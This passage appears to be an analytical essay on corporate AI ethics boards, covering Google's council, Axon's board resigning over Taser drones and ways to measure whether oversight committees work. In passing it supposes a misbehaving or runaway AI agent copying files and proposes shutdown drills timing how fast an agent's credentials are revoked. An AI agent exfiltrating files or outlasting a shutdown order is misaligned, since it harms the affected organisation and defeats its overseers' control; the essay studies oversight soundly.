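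The immediate cause of the council's collapse was the choice of members, which Google had apparently not discussed enough with the people who would object. The council's lack of power was a separate problem. Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in AI Business' *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week*, called membership an "unpaid, toothless position" and doubted that four meetings a year could give members a clear understanding of Google's work. The council never gave any advice, so its collapse cannot show whether Google would have followed any.

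The board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted long enough for its members to see their influence in some of the company's decisions, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). In May 2022 the board considered a small pilot of Taser-equipped drones for police and voted 8 to 4 against it. Later that month, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. About a week later, Axon announced that it would develop the drones for schools, a use the board had never evaluated, according to the Policing Project report by the departing members.

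Nine of the twelve members resigned. Axon halted the project at about the same time, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, although the members' later report describes the company as still pursuing the idea. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) quotes Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, as saying he had begged the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to announce the plan without consulting the board, "as our operating principles required". It also reports that Axon later bought a company that makes military drones.

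Smith argued that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety, but a chief executive can start a debate without committing the company to a product. Axon's board had a formal right to be consulted but could not enforce it. Its members could resign only once, though their resignation drew far more attention than their vote.

### Respectability without power

Critics think such boards mainly protect the company's reputation. One contributor to MIT Technology Review's discussion of the Google council wrote that serving on an ethics board is nobody's day job and that such boards "at best provide insight and at worst cover". Such cover could directly harm security, because a customer who hears that experts oversee a vendor's AI may ask fewer questions about the vendor's tests, and a director may assume that the experts have seen evidence that nobody showed them.

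Defenders reply that a company can give a board authority and access from the start. Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) quotes Piper's proposal for a board that would meet more often, include more of the people affected, and publish specific recommendations. Google would have to say whether it had followed each one and explain why. These changes would make it harder for Google to ignore the board's advice quietly, though they would not give the board a veto.

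Some bodies with more power or access did achieve something. OpenAI's safety committee twice asked for a model to be delayed, its chair testified. The Cyber Safety Review Board could not give orders, but its questions led Microsoft to correct a public account of a serious breach. Both bodies had information about particular decisions or failures. Google's council never received such information.

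The critics are right about boards that depend on the company for information, publicity and their members' seats, but their argument does not apply to a management committee that can withhold an agent's credentials. Defenders can claim only so much for good design, because at Axon a written right to be consulted achieved little when the chief executive was in a hurry. None of these cases shows how much harm a stronger board would have prevented.

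### The data that would settle the question

A useful study would start with the figures on refusals that the surveys of companies lack and check them against network logs. The number of refusals alone is easy to inflate, because a committee can reject hopeless proposals to look strict. A record that also gives the reason for each decision and what the department did next is harder to fake.

The time it takes to shut a system down is probably the best early measure of whether such bodies improve security. An organisation can run a drill that measures the time from the order to switch off an agent until the last of the agent's credentials stops working. A hundred organisations running a drill every quarter would produce 400 measurements a year, but would report only about one breach at the 1.3% rate in the company data from 2005 to 2013. Faster shutdowns don't prove that less harm occurs,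 but they limit how long a misbehaving agent can keep copying files.

Staged attacks can help correct for undetected incidents by estimating the share that staff notice. In the invented example, testers could plant 20 harmless incidents at the governed firm. If staff noticed 12, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, and dividing the 4.8 reported incidents by 0.6 would recover the true figure of 8. But with only 20 tests, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, which puts the true number of incidents between 6 and 12, a range that includes the ungoverned firm's 10. With 200 tests, the range would narrow to roughly 7 to 9, if the staged incidents resembled real ones.

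Researchers also need incident counts from outside the organisation, because customers, security researchers and the victims of a runaway agent can notice failures that it missed. Cyber insurers may have the most useful records, since they ask applicants about their security before a loss and learn what the loss cost afterwards. However, they see only insured losses, and a company with a good committee may be more willing to file a claim.

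Even with perfect counts, companies with and without committees would be hard to compare, because companies often create committees after a breach. A corporate group with 60 subsidiaries could avoid this problem by setting up governing bodies in 20 randomly chosen subsidiaries each year and comparing them with the subsidiaries still waiting. The US government missed a similar opportunity when it told all its large agencies to convene AI boards by the same deadline, which left no comparable agencies without one.
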